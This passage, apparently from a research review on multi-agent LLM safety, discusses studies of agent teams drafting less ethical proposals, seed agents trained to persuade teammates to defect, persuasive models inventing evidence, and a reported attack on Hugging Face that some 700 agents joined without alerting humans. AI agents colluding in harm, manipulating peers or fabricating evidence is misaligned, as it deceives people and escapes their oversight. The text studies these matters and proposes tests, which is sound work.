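The second premise, that good behaviour includes persuading others to behave well, combines two things that developers can train separately. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up simulated consultancies where agents with different roles emailed one another to produce a business proposal. They based ten scenarios on conduct that US regulators had penalised. In one, a regional bank wants to grow its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued by making discriminatory loans.

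Agents working alone sometimes refused to write a proposal. In the consultancies, when some agents refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on with whoever was willing. The agents that refused had behaved well by the usual standards for a single model, but they had little effect on the proposal.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancies' work scored 2.92 points lower than the single agents' on a seven-point ethics scale. Excluding all refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points, so most of it came from agents that wrote something worse than a single agent would have. A language model did the scoring. Human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74 proposals, although their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (correlation 0.57).

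Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a strong model does persuade its teammates when told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cooperative prompt outperformed the seed agent, and whoever runs a group of agents usually writes their prompts. The sepsis experiment also offers some support. Giving the team a group chat partly closed the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which may mean that more capable models make better use of a chance to coordinate.

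For a company that runs all of its own agents, a capable model with a well-written prompt may be the best choice. But much of the benefit comes from the instruction to cooperate, since Gemini did worse than the seed agent without it. Gemini might follow an instruction to defect just as well.

### Influence in either direction

Hsing and colleagues showed that a model can also be trained to persuade teammates not to cooperate. They repeated their training with the same teacher, Kimi K2, but replaced the cooperative examples with arguments for defecting. One of the resulting seed agents reduced cooperation in a team of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%.

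Part of that drop comes from the seed agent's own vote. In the voting model used earlier, a cooperation rate of 62% means that each Llama agent votes to cooperate about 56% of the time. If a silent agent that always defects replaces one of them, the team needs three of the other four votes. The probability of getting them is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴,

which is about 42% when p is 56%. The vote alone could therefore explain 20 of the 49 points. To bring the rate down to 13%, each teammate's probability of voting to cooperate also has to fall from 56% to about 35%. That shift of 21 points is almost the same as the 22 points by which a cooperative Llama seed moved Llama teammates the other way.

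The seed agent may have had an easy case to make. Llama teams also started at 62% in the bare version of the game, where the instructions leave room for a selfish reading. If Hsing and colleagues ran the defection test in that version, the seed agent didn't have to argue against the team's stated aim, as it would have in the trade or graphics-processor scenarios. Llama's results in the bare version varied a lot from game to game, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

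Training a seed agent also takes little compute. Three passes through the cooperative training set, including the context for each reply, come to about 1.6 billion tokens. Qwen3-14B's original training used about 22,000 times as many. Anyone can download Qwen3-14B, so someone who couldn't afford to train a large model could still produce a persuasive small one.

The most influential agent in a group may therefore be one of the smallest models, and it may be arguing for defection. Checking only the largest models for risk would miss it.

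Capability tests would probably miss it too. A coding test doesn't measure how well a model persuades its teammates or what it will argue for, and the total score can hide even changes in coding. The cooperative seed agent matched the original Qwen3-14B's coding score, although each solved 13 problems that the other failed.

A well-informed agent does not necessarily protect the group either. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent consults several others before making a decision. A mistaken consensus among the advisers could override what the deciding agent knew to be correct. The advisers' apparent intelligence and style of argument also affected the decision.

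### The risks of unconditional cooperation

Even the cooperative seed agent may not be safe to deploy, because it learned in training to keep cooperating with a rival that exploits it. Both the meta-prompt and the quality filter favoured this behaviour.

We can compare this policy with tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move. The table shows each team's points over a whole game.

| Team's policy | Against a rival that always defects (team / rival) | Against a rival that always cooperates (team / rival) |
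|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −150 / +150 | +75 / +75 |
| Tit for tat | −78 / −66 | +75 / +75 |
| Always defect | −75 / −75 | +150 / −150 |

Against a rival that always defects, the team scores only 3 points less with tit for tat than with constant defection, but 75 points less with unconditional cooperation. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation do equally well against a cooperative rival.

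Worse, a team that always cooperates gives a rival that knows this an incentive to defect. The rival earns 150 points by always defecting and 75 by always cooperating. If the team plays tit for tat instead, the rival still earns 75 by always cooperating but ends up with −66 by always defecting.

Hsing and colleagues chose the two teams' combined score as their goal, and unconditional cooperation is the best policy on that measure. Against an opponent that always defects, it brings the total to 0, compared with −144 for tit for tat. But the combined score doesn't show how the points are divided. A purchasing agent that kept accepting bad deals from a dishonest supplier could do well on this measure while its company lost money.

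Persuasion makes this worse. When the seed agent argues better, a hostile rival can exploit more of its teammates as well as the agent itself.

If one team defects by mistake, two teams playing strict tit for tat can keep punishing each other for the rest of the game, so there is a case for some forgiveness. A safer seed agent might overlook an occasional defection, stop cooperating after repeated ones, and resume when the rival does. Developers could train this by keeping examples in which the speaker argues for a proportionate response. The existing filter would probably discard those examples.

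Agents can also cooperate to do harm. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a cooperative norm isn't benign if the norm is harmful. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Some helped the others even though it set back their own tasks. One agent declined to take part and another talked a fellow agent out of one plan, but ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found none that alerted a human.

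### Why one agent doesn't predict a group

The remaining assumption is that we can predict how a group will behave from how its members behave alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* and found that it failed. They used a very simple game, which makes the reasons easier to see.

In each step of the game, two agents picked at random from the group each choose one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the group. The game usually ends when the whole group has settled on one word. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, which was GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

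Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his". Yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference the agents already had, or create one where they had none.

The number of agents also mattered. A single GPT-4o agent was neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98%, and groups of a thousand in practically every run. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more, so testing Llama alone or in groups of up to five would have missed the reversal.

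In a small group, the outcome depends heavily on chance. A word that happens to get ahead soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group settles on it. In a large group, these early leads tend to cancel out, and the outcome depends on how agents respond to the mix of words they remember. An agent may favour one word at the start but lean towards the other after a few mixed encounters.

Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with the equation

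dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, meaning they remember a particular sequence of choices. The share falls as those agents have new encounters and move to other states. It rises when an agent in state i meets one in state j and ends up in state k, which happens with probability Pₖ(i, j). Given these probabilities and a starting point, the equation gives the word the group will reach.

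If there are two words to choose from and an agent remembers up to five encounters, its memory can be in any of 1,365 states. Testing an agent before it has met any others covers only one of those states. The group's behaviour depends on many of the rest, so a single-agent test leaves out most of the information needed to predict it.

This experiment is very different from a team deciding whether to cooperate. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between individual and group preferences, and neither word in a pair is the right answer. They used only groups of identical agents and did not set out to compare model sizes. Group size still mattered when agents also gave short reasons for their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether preferences can reverse in that version. The experiment does show that good behaviour by one agent, even a very capable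 one, is not enough to predict what a group of its copies will do.

### What to test

Developers should therefore test groups directly, at the sizes they intend to deploy. They should also use the same mix of models and division of roles, since changing either can alter the result.

One useful test is to place a single agent that knows about the harm, as a coder in the sepsis experiment might after running the finished program, in a group that is heading for a harmful decision. Researchers can then record whether that agent speaks up and whether the others change their decision. A second test would place one agent that argues for something harmful in a group that is behaving well. A safe group needs to do well on both, because a team that follows every confident speaker would pass the first test and fail the second.

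Agents may vote unanimously even when some of them have doubts, so counting votes isn't enough to detect dissent. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that gave in to a majority often still internally represented a fact that supported their original, correct answer. In the Qwen models, strengthening that representation restored the original answer. The models were small, and most of the experiments used scripted peers that repeated a single sentence. Researchers could look for hidden doubts by asking each agent privately for its view before and after the discussion.

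When a group fails these tests, giving one member authority may be a more reliable remedy than training its members to persuade. In the sepsis experiment, having agents review one another's work did not dependably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the project manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file. That coder could fix a faulty module without having to persuade the agent that wrote it. This only works where someone can assign such authority, so persuasion will matter more among agents that belong to different companies.

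Persuasion should be scored separately from capability. A model's math or coding score can't substitute for a persuasion score, as the seed agent shows, and neither can its parameter count. The persuasion score should also record what the model was arguing for, since the same ability can raise cooperation or destroy it.

Researchers should check honesty in the same tests. The prosecutor models trained by Wei and colleagues became far more persuasive but also invented more evidence, and a test that counted only changed minds would have missed the increase in invented evidence. Fact-checking every argument that changes a vote would show how much of a model's influence depends on false claims. Repeating the test with listeners that can look up the facts would also help, because a model that persuades by inventing evidence should then lose much of its advantage.
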